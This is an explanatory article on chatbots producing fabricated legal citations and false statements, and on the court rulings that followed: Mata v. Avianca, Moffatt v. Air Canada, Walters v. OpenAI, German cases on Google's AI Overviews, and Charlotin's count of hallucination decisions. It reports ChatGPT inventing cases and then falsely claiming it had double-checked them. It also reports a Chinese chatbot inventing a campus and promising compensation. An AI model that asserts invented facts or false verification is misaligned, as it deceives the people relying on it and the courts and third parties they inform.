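# Fabricated legal citations and chatbot falsehoods in court

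## Mata v. Avianca (2023): invented cases in a federal court

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision that does not exist. Such citations became a regular problem for judges after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. When people asked it for legal authorities, it produced fluent, detailed ones, some of them fictitious, and lawyers submitted these to courts. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against a Colombian airline, a federal judge in New York penalized two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. Courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions on the same problem, and a Canadian tribunal has ruled on the related question of who is responsible for a false statement by a company's own chatbot.

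### Citations, and how a model comes to invent one

American courts decide cases partly by looking at precedents, which are earlier decisions in similar cases. A higher court's precedents bind the courts below it, and precedents from other courts may still persuade. Lawyers therefore cite cases when arguing a point of law, and each citation tells the opponent and the judge where to find the decision so they can check it.

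The most damaging citation in *Mata* was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". The parties' names come first. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals; 925 is the volume and 1339 is the page where the decision begins. The parentheses give the court and the year; "11th Cir." is the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Each case also has a docket number, the court's own file number, so a reader can check in several independent ways that the case is real.

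A program that predicts text can easily imitate the form of a case citation. Volumes are published in order, so a volume number corresponds to a year, and airline cases usually have an airline in the name. But no rule determines which litigants go with page 1339 of volume 925, so the only way to know is to have seen the citation and remembered it.

Which case appears on which page of a law reporter is an arbitrary fact in the sense used by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, meaning that no pattern in the data lets anyone work it out. Their main example is a person's birthday. Such facts are central to their explanation of fluent false output, which is called "hallucination", though the name is contested. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and this training pushes its probabilities toward those of the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that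 such a model must then get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share that appears only once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model will get at least roughly 20% of them wrong. The model could still answer "I don't know", but they argue that later training and testing discourage this, as school exams do. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, which is more than a blank. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

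### The suit and the research

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York on August 27, 2019. The fullest account of how his lawyers handled the claim is Castel (2023), *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the ruling by P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in the case.

The Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives an injured passenger two years to sue. Mata sued in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which automatically halted ("stayed") lawsuits against it. The parties dropped that suit, and Mata filed a new one on February 2, 2022, more than two years and five months after the flight. Avianca moved the case from state to federal court and in January 2023 asked for dismissal because the two years had run out.

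Mata's side responded that New York's three-year limit applied instead, or that the bankruptcy stay had paused ("tolled") the two-year limit. Mata's side needed a precedent for the tolling argument, but real precedent went against it. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a passenger on a flight to Jamaica had made the same argument about American Airlines' bankruptcy in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York and lost.

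Steven A. Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. He had practiced for about thirty years, by his own account exclusively in state court. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two standard legal databases, and its subscription to another service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. A partner attributed the limited access to a billing error, according to the reporter Matthew Russell Lee's live notes of the later hearing (*Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*). Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a "super search engine".

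Schwartz later gave the court the history of his prompts. The first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the convention. ChatGPT gave some background on the treaty and on bankruptcy stays, cautioned that the answer depended on the country, and then stated that bankruptcy does toll the period, but it cited no cases. Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support", followed by "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had tolled the limit, and then "show me more cases". These requests all presupposed that such cases existed. Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up." According to Lee's notes from the hearing, the judge asked whether Schwartz had ever asked what the law was, or only for a case on his side.

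When Schwartz wrote the brief, he had summaries and excerpts of the cases but no complete opinions. He was not admitted to practice in that federal district, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, testified that he checked the draft for grammar and "flow" but read none of the cases.

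The brief, LoDuca (2023), *Affirmation in Opposition*, quotes "Varghese" at length. In the quoted passage, the Eleventh Circuit considers the argument that a bankruptcy tolled the convention's limit, and answers "We agree." A second long quotation comes from "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", on which "Varghese" supposedly relied, and it fits Mata's case remarkably closely. In it, an airline goes bankrupt, passengers sue within three years but after the deadline, and the court lets them. Among the real cases in the brief, Castel found one that fully supported the point it was cited for and one that partly did. Both concerned the general test for dismissing a suit.

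### Warnings and a second filing

Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15, in five pages, that they could not find most of the cases. They listed seven they could not find and put the names in quotation marks. The programmer Simon Willison's timeline of the court papers, Willison (2023), *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, reproduces their passage on "Varghese", which says they had found neither the decision "nor any case bearing any resemblance to it". LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz unread. Schwartz read it and told himself that ChatGPT must have found the cases somewhere. He remembered thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished," although the citation was to a printed book.

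Castel also searched for the cases and had no more success than Avianca. On April 11 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions or have the suit dismissed, and on April 12 he added "Zicherman" to the list. Schwartz later admitted he had understood from the orders that the court had looked for the cases and failed to find them. LoDuca asked for an extra week, saying he was away on vacation, when it was actually Schwartz who was away.

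On April 25 the court received LoDuca (2023), *Affidavit*, with eight decisions attached. LoDuca swore that he had been unable to locate "Zicherman". He added that six of the texts might be incomplete because they contained only what was "made available by online database". Those six were fake, and the database was ChatGPT. (Willison noticed the down arrow of ChatGPT's interface in the scans of five exhibits.) Schwartz had drafted the affidavit, walked it twenty feet to LoDuca's office for a signature, and notarized it himself with a January date because he had reused an old form.

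### The "Varghese" opinion

Once the judge had the excerpts, he examined "Varghese" in detail. It superficially resembles a real decision, with a docket number, 18-13694, and a panel of three real judges. Two of them sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The third, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth, which proves little by itself because federal judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts. But the docket number belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the cited page falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk also confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

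The story inside falls apart as well. It starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese. Then the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, whom the airline has turned away from an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one type of bankruptcy, Chapter 7, as a tactical response to losing in the lower court; later, without explanation, he is in another type, Chapter 13. The airline goes bankrupt too, in China. Arbitration comes up abruptly, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". (He also wrote "fake" and "bogus", and never "hallucination".)

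The judge also looked up the citations within "Varghese." The table lists "Varghese" and the six other citations that lead to a different case from the one named.

| Citation | What stands there, according to Castel |
|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States (11th Cir. 2008) |
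| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House (11th Cir. 1984) |
| Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | United States v. Clerkley (4th Cir. 1977) |
| Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders in other cases (11th Cir.) |
| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Witt v. Metropolitan Life (11th Cir. 2014) |
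| In re BDC 56 LLC, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | In re 652 West 160th LLC (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

In all six rows where Castel gives a year for the real case, it matches the year of the invented one, and in four of the seven rows the court also matches. ChatGPT's output got the regular part of a citation right (volume 772 goes with 2014) but not the arbitrary part, which is what case appears on what page. Seven citations are a small sample, but this is the pattern one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' account.

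Two of the invented cases share names with real ones. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, and it concerned whether relatives can recover damages for losing a dead person's companionship. The real *In re BDC 56* dates from 2003. Neither real case discusses the bankruptcy stay.

Other citations in "Varghese" lead to the case they name but misdescribe it. *Kaiser Steel v. W.S. Ranch* (1968) is cited as authority on the bankruptcy stay, but it concerns a federal suit that should have waited for the New Mexico courts. This is a misrepresented authority, meaning a real decision cited for something it does not say. The citation to *El Al v. Tseng* (1999) includes a false quotation, meaning quoted words that do not appear in the real decision. The quotation describes the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but the Supreme Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999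 and the convention dates from that May. *In re Rimstat*, also cited as authority on the stay, is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. The *Kaiser Steel* and *Tseng* citations were both in the March 1 brief, so anyone who had looked up even the real cases would have seen that something was wrong.

### Admission and hearing

On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions, the penalties a court imposes for misconduct in a case. On May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's reply, Schwartz admitted in an affidavit that the cases had come from ChatGPT. He was the first person at the firm to admit this.

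Schwartz attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. The output contained an apology, a claim to have double-checked, and an assurance that the case "does indeed exist" on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Willison pointed out that the program could not double-check anything. It produced the claim because replies like that tend to follow such questions in ordinary text.

In May, Schwartz said these answers had falsely reassured him. In a June 6 declaration, he wrote that he had asked the question only after the May 4 order, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. The two accounts contradict each other, and the judge held the change against him.

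On May 27, Willison tried to make ChatGPT expand the bare "Varghese" citation into a full case. It sometimes produced a realistic summary and sometimes apologized for finding nothing, and he wondered whether someone had put work into those exhibits to cover up the first mistake. He recognized that the test was weak because ChatGPT might have changed since the winter. Castel did not find that Schwartz had knowingly manufactured anything.

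At the hearing on June 8, both lawyers testified under oath. LoDuca admitted that he had not read any of the cases and that he had not been the one going on vacation. Schwartz admitted that he had searched for "Varghese" and "couldn't find it". His affidavit had described ChatGPT as a "supplement" to his research, but when Judge Castel asked what it had supplemented, Schwartz conceded that his research had consisted of using ChatGPT. He also testified that he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe that a litigator with thirty years' experience would think this, and Schwartz agreed moments later that it meant the Federal Reporter.

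### Rule 11 and subjective bad faith

Castel ruled on June 22. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and he applied an existing federal rule, Rule 11. Under that rule, whoever signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer can be wrong about the law without violating the rule, but a fake opinion is neither existing law nor a ground for changing it.

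The harder issue was the lawyers' state of mind. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that the court can penalize an objectively unreasonable statement. Here the judge had raised the matter himself, so the lawyers had no such grace period. In that situation, the appeals court above him requires subjective bad faith, not just carelessness. The lawyer must have known that something was false or consciously avoided finding out. Conscious avoidance, a test from criminal law, means that a person is aware of a high probability that something is so and deliberately avoids confirming it.

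Castel inferred Schwartz's awareness from the warnings he had received. Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, understood the court's orders, and failed to find either "Varghese" or "Zicherman", yet he prepared the April 25 affidavit as if the excerpts were genuine. His testimony left it unclear whether he had searched for "Varghese" before March 1 or only before April 25. Castel thought this made no difference, since either way Schwartz knew before a filing that he could not find the case and did not say so. Castel treated the "supplement" claim and the conflicting stories about the screenshots as further evidence. Schwartz's original decision to trust ChatGPT is not part of the formal finding of bad faith, and Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would have been merely unreasonable.

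Castel was stricter with LoDuca, finding that his March 1 signature was itself an act of bad faith. He reasoned that an inadequate check of the cases might have been only unreasonable, but LoDuca had not checked them at all. This is the most debatable step in the opinion. Nobody had yet questioned the cases on March 1, and trusting a colleague of 25 years looks more like carelessness than like suppressing a suspicion. Castel answered that LoDuca knew how little Schwartz knew of federal law and how limited the firm's research tools were. LoDuca's later conduct is clearer evidence of bad faith. He swore to an affidavit without any basis for knowing whether it was true, and he lied about the vacation.

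Rule 11 also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a filing is baseless and leaves it in place is responsible for that too. Nobody at the firm asked to withdraw the March 1 brief. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

The firm disagreed, calling its failure to believe that software could invent cases "a good-faith mistake" in a statement that appears in the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. According to Lee's notes, Schwartz's counsel had argued at the hearing that ChatGPT came with no disclaimers. But a footer on every page, which Willison quotes, warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", though Willison doubted that anyone reads such things. The firm's defense is believable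 for Schwartz in February, but much harder to accept for April, when he had looked for the cases himself and found nothing.

### The penalty

Castel fined LoDuca, Schwartz and the firm $5,000, for which they were jointly liable. He also ordered them to send Mata a letter enclosing the opinion, the hearing transcript and the April 25 filing, and to write to each real judge falsely named as the author of one of the six fake opinions. He did not order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

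The sum is small because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter these lawyers and others from repeating the conduct. Castel thought these lawyers were unlikely to do it again. They had clean disciplinary records, he believed their remorse was sincere, and the publicity had already hurt them. They had not acted for money or out of malice. The firm had already arranged training on AI, so he had no need to order more, and Avianca had not asked for its legal fees. Castel also considered whether the federal crime of forging a judge's signature or a court's seal applied, and concluded that it did not because the fake opinions carried neither.

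Castel dismissed Mata's suit the same day. He held that the convention's two-year deadline is a condition of suing at all, and that a bankruptcy stay does not pause it. The law firm Seyfarth stressed in a note on the case that he dismissed the suit because of the deadline, not the lawyers' misconduct.

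## Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) and liability for what a chatbot says

Castel's ruling in *Mata* concerned lawyers who had submitted ChatGPT's output to a court, so he did not have to decide whether a company is responsible for its own chatbot's false statements. On February 14, 2024, a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website and ordered it to pay a passenger $812.02 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars).

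### The bereavement fare

The facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), written by tribunal member Christopher Rivers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer.

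The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada stated the opposite, that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Rivers does not record whether Moffatt opened the link. Moffatt phoned the airline on November 11 and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. No evidence shows that the employee mentioned when a customer had to apply.

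Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, on November 16, a ticket back for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days, and months of emails followed. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt claimed $880 at the tribunal without a lawyer.

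### The five elements

Moffatt did not name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone who owes another person a duty of care carelessly makes a false statement, and the other person reasonably relies on it and loses money. He took the test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. A claimant has to prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not):

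1. **A duty of care.** Rivers found one in the commercial relationship between a service provider and its customer.
2. **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's actual policy, and the airline's representative had called its words misleading.
3. **Negligence.** A company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not.
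4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. **Resulting loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and pursued the refund diligently afterward, which fitted that account.

The finding of negligence has the least reasoning behind it. Air Canada argued in its defense that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. That is a good reason to call Moffatt's reliance reasonable, but it has little to do with why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or what the airline did to catch such errors. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry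 Sookman called the lack of information on this point unfortunate. In his view, Air Canada might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was inaccurate without being negligent, but it did neither.

### The separate-entity argument and the missing contract

Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also excuse it for what its human staff tell customers. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory is Rivers's reading of the airline's argument, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline itself. He answered that a chatbot, though interactive, "is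 still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window.

Courts had held companies responsible for what their computers did long before *Moffatt*. Sookman cites a 1972 American appeal, *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, in which the court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. He also cites a British Columbia judge who wrote, in a case about a property website, that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

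Air Canada's second defense relied on its tariff, the document that contains an airline's terms of carriage. The airline described what it said the tariff provided but did not file the relevant part. Rivers rejected the defense for lack of proof, holding that a "sophisticated litigant" should know it has to produce a contract to rely on it. He did not decide whether a suitable clause would have protected the airline. Sookman noted that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any disclaimer in the website's terms either, so the case gives no guidance on whether one would have worked.

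### The award

Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement. Rivers measured the loss as the price Moffatt paid minus the tickets' market value, and took the $380 bereavement fare as that value. Air Canada was best placed to prove a different fare and had not tried, so he inferred that it had no helpful evidence. To the $380 he added the taxes and airport charges that Moffatt had left out, which made the damages $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The airline also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered, but Moffatt had never accepted it.

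The damages should have been $670.88, $20 more than Rivers awarded, because he got two totals wrong. His line items for the flight to Toronto at the reduced fare add up to $464.23, but he gives $474.23. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, the total Moffatt had used, but Rivers changed it to $1,630.36.

### How much the decision settles

*Moffatt* attracted attention around the world, but it is a weak precedent. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today acknowledged, and its decisions do not bind courts. Within days, specialists discussed the case on a mailing list for scholars of the law of obligations (contracts, civil wrongs and related claims). Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, introduced it as a low-level decision in which the problem is "only rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar cases. Barry Allan, of the University of Otago, suspected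 that the airline's lawyers had not bothered to develop their arguments for such a minor tribunal. He wondered whether they were thinking of defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. But an employee had represented Air Canada, and Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, pointed out that parties generally have to appear before this tribunal without lawyers. That rule may explain the thin argument better than indifference does.

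Nobody in the thread defended the airline's position outright. Kelvin Low thought Rivers's main holding "must be correct", since a company can make statements with any technology it likes, predictable or random, but should expect to be liable if they are false. He was more curious about whether the tariff's terms would survive scrutiny against a consumer.

Nothing in the case shows that a language model was involved. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Language models already existed, so the date alone proves little. But an airline spokesperson later said that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. The wrong answer may have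 been a stock reply that somebody wrote badly or failed to update. After reading the article, Sookman added a note to his commentary saying that, if the spokesperson was right, the decision affirms long-standing law on programmed computers and offers no insight into AI chatbots.

### Developers of general chatbots

The chatbot in Moffatt was on Air Canada's own site and gave a customer wrong information about the airline's fares. Air Canada knew the correct policy and could have checked the answer against it. A developer whose chatbot answers questions about anything is in a different position, and the people its errors harm may never have dealt with the developer. The litigator Meghan Bridges told National Magazine that the big open question was whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. In the same article, Sookman raised the question of whether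 a person can reasonably rely on an AI's advice while knowing that such systems are unreliable.

An early American ruling on a developer's liability came in a defamation case against OpenAI. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) says the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, claiming that the false statement to Riehl had damaged his reputation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial on May 19, 2025. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports the date and outcome.

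The disclaimers helped OpenAI a great deal. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", so on that reasoning it carried no defamatory meaning. ChatGPT's page carried the same warning, about people, places and facts, that figured in *Mata*, and its output had included a notice that it could not access the internet, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Riehl, the only known reader, also admitted that he had not believed the summary, so he had not relied on it.

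She also gave grounds that did not depend on Riehl. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply by releasing ChatGPT while knowing it would produce falsehoods. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her reply that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He could not. According to the ABA Journal, he had also suffered no actual damages and had never asked for a correction. This was an easy case for OpenAI. If a false accusation reached a reader as trusting as Schwartz, a court would find it harder to conclude that nobody took it for fact.

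In China, a man surnamed Liang sued an AI chatbot's developer for 9,999 yuan over an answer it gave him. In June 2025 he had used the chatbot to look up a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, Sixth Tone reports, further output repeated the claim. The chatbot also generated a promise, quoted in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". The output recommended suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court, and Liang filed his case there.

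The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It reasoned that an AI has no legal capacity and so cannot make a binding promise, and it did not treat the output as an offer by the developer. Rivers had also refused to regard a chatbot as a legal person, and so held Air Canada liable. The two results are compatible because Moffatt complained of a false statement on a company's website, and his claim did not depend on the chatbot having made a contract. Liang wanted the court to enforce a commitment that no person at the company had made.

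Liang's other argument, that the false information had misled him, is closer to Moffatt's. According to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, the court classed the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove both that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered concrete damage, and a wrong answer alone was not enough. His case for reliance was also weak, because he had challenged the answer during the conversation. *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and transparency and "pragmatic on accuracy", which suggests that clear warnings count in a developer's favor.

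### Google's AI summaries and the Starbuck case

Google's AI Overviews fall between a company website and a general chatbot. They summarize pages Google did not write, but Google publishes the summaries on its own search site. A Munich regional court ruled on May 28 that such a summary is Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026).

Two related publishing companies brought the case. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one company's trading name together with the German word for "scam". That search produced overviews that began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to dubious practices such as subscription traps. The overviews mixed in information about other businesses, with which the publishers swore they had no connection. One of the listed sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

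Under German case law, a search engine normally has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it cannot vet the whole internet. This resembles the case law Allan had wondered about in connection with Air Canada. The Munich judges declined to extend the German rule to AI Overviews, which reworded, arranged and evaluated material and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms and could compare a summary with its sources, and people could search the web without the feature. The court therefore treated Google as directly responsible, under a rule that requires neither fault nor proof that any reader acted on the falsehood.

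Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that whoever makes a statement is still liable for it even if readers could disprove it with further research. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews contained no notice that they might be unreliable, and the judges added that a summary nobody could trust without checking every link would be much less useful. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* cites studies in which barely 1 percent of users clicked a source in an AI Overview, so the judges' assumption that readers are in a hurry seems realistic.

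The ruling, an interim injunction, forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained in February. Google said it would appeal, according to Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle. Another German court dismissed a similar claim by a surgeon but accepted that Google can be liable in principle, The Next Web reports. A Hamburg court had also held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that a German association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

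American law requires more of a claimant, but a defamation suit over AI output can still proceed after *Walters*. On July 24, 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the activist Robert Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google invoked its disclaimers and *Walters*. Adams replied that Cason had decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas nothing yet showed which warning, if any, Google had shown the people who read about Starbuck. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

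Starbuck's claim also differs from Walters's because he says he had complained to Google publicly since December 2023 and sent its legal department two letters in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If he proves that the responsible people at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, he may be able to show actual malice. So far he has had to show very little, because a Delaware complaint survives if success is merely possible. Google also assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that.

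Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on output from the tools he is suing over. He cites output stating that Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a bias engineered to damage people like him. Google objected that he could not consistently call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and rely on what it produced about itself. Adams let the allegations stand because she had to draw inferences in his favor. The output is the same sort of evidence as Schwartz's "Varghese" screenshots, and it will be worth little unless Google's own records support it.

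## Court decisions on fabricated citations since 2023: the count and the penalties

Castel meant the penalty in *Mata* partly to deter other lawyers, but courts have since dealt with fabricated citations more than two thousand times. Most published figures on the problem, including those that judges cite, come from a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

### What Charlotin counts

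Charlotin had built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations for his doctoral thesis at Cambridge. In April 2025, while teaching the limits of language models in law, he noticed how little data existed on their false output. He started collecting cases to find out whether it was "actually an issue" (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on false material made by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls a judgment call. The count excludes fake citations that no court noticed. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag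 the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

Charlotin sorts the false material into four main categories, as fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or outdated (a repealed law, for instance). His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The list includes experts and judges as well as lawyers and litigants. In November 2025 a German court reduced an expert's fee to zero over fabricated material, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had used false quotations. That same month, Charlotin recorded a case in Indiana in which a plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more fabrications.

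Some entries are older than *Mata*. On April 14, 2023, Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for a submission accompanied by a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT, though the fable was not a fake precedent. *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided on May 8, 2023, is closer to *Mata*. The Court of Appeal of Western Australia found that a man without a lawyer had cited authorities that "do not exist", but the judges only suspected that he had used a program like ChatGPT.

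### Growth, and who files the citations

Charlotin's database had about 120 cases in May 2025, 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, when Robert's profile appeared. Part of that growth comes from Charlotin adding older decisions, but most of the decisions are recent. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took the American figures from the database on July 27, 2026. She found 11 decisions from 2023 and 37 from 2024, with a sharp increase after that.

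| United States | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges and experts | 8 | 6 |
| Decisions with a monetary penalty | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals for professional discipline | 59 | 21 |

About 60% of the American decisions concern self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. The proportion was much the same in October 2025, when Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found 160 such cases in the database and 114 involving lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, her paper, focuses on the lawyers. Half of their 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Schwartz, whose small firm had a limited subscription to a legal research database, was typical of the lawyers in later cases. Pfefferkorn's figures do not show that small firms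 are more careless, because she had no count of how many filings they make or how often they use AI. Only 34 of the 114 decisions identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

Courts imposed a monetary penalty in 19% of the 2025 decisions but 9% of those from 2026, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. These are Langham's own numbers, and they don't obviously support her view that the penalties amount to a crackdown. Some of the 2026 cases were probably unfinished in July, since an entry can be an order to explain the citations, issued months before the penalty. Even so, a typical decision on the list ends in a warning or in nothing. Of 50 consecutive entries dated November 4 to 17, 2025, four have a figure in the penalty column.

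### Whether the problem is shrinking

In February 2026 Jennifer Walker Elrod, chief judge of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin's count has since fallen. He logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools and doesn't consider the problem a major one, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Playing the problem down is not in his commercial interest, since he has built a citation checker called PelAIkan and offers demonstrations of it.

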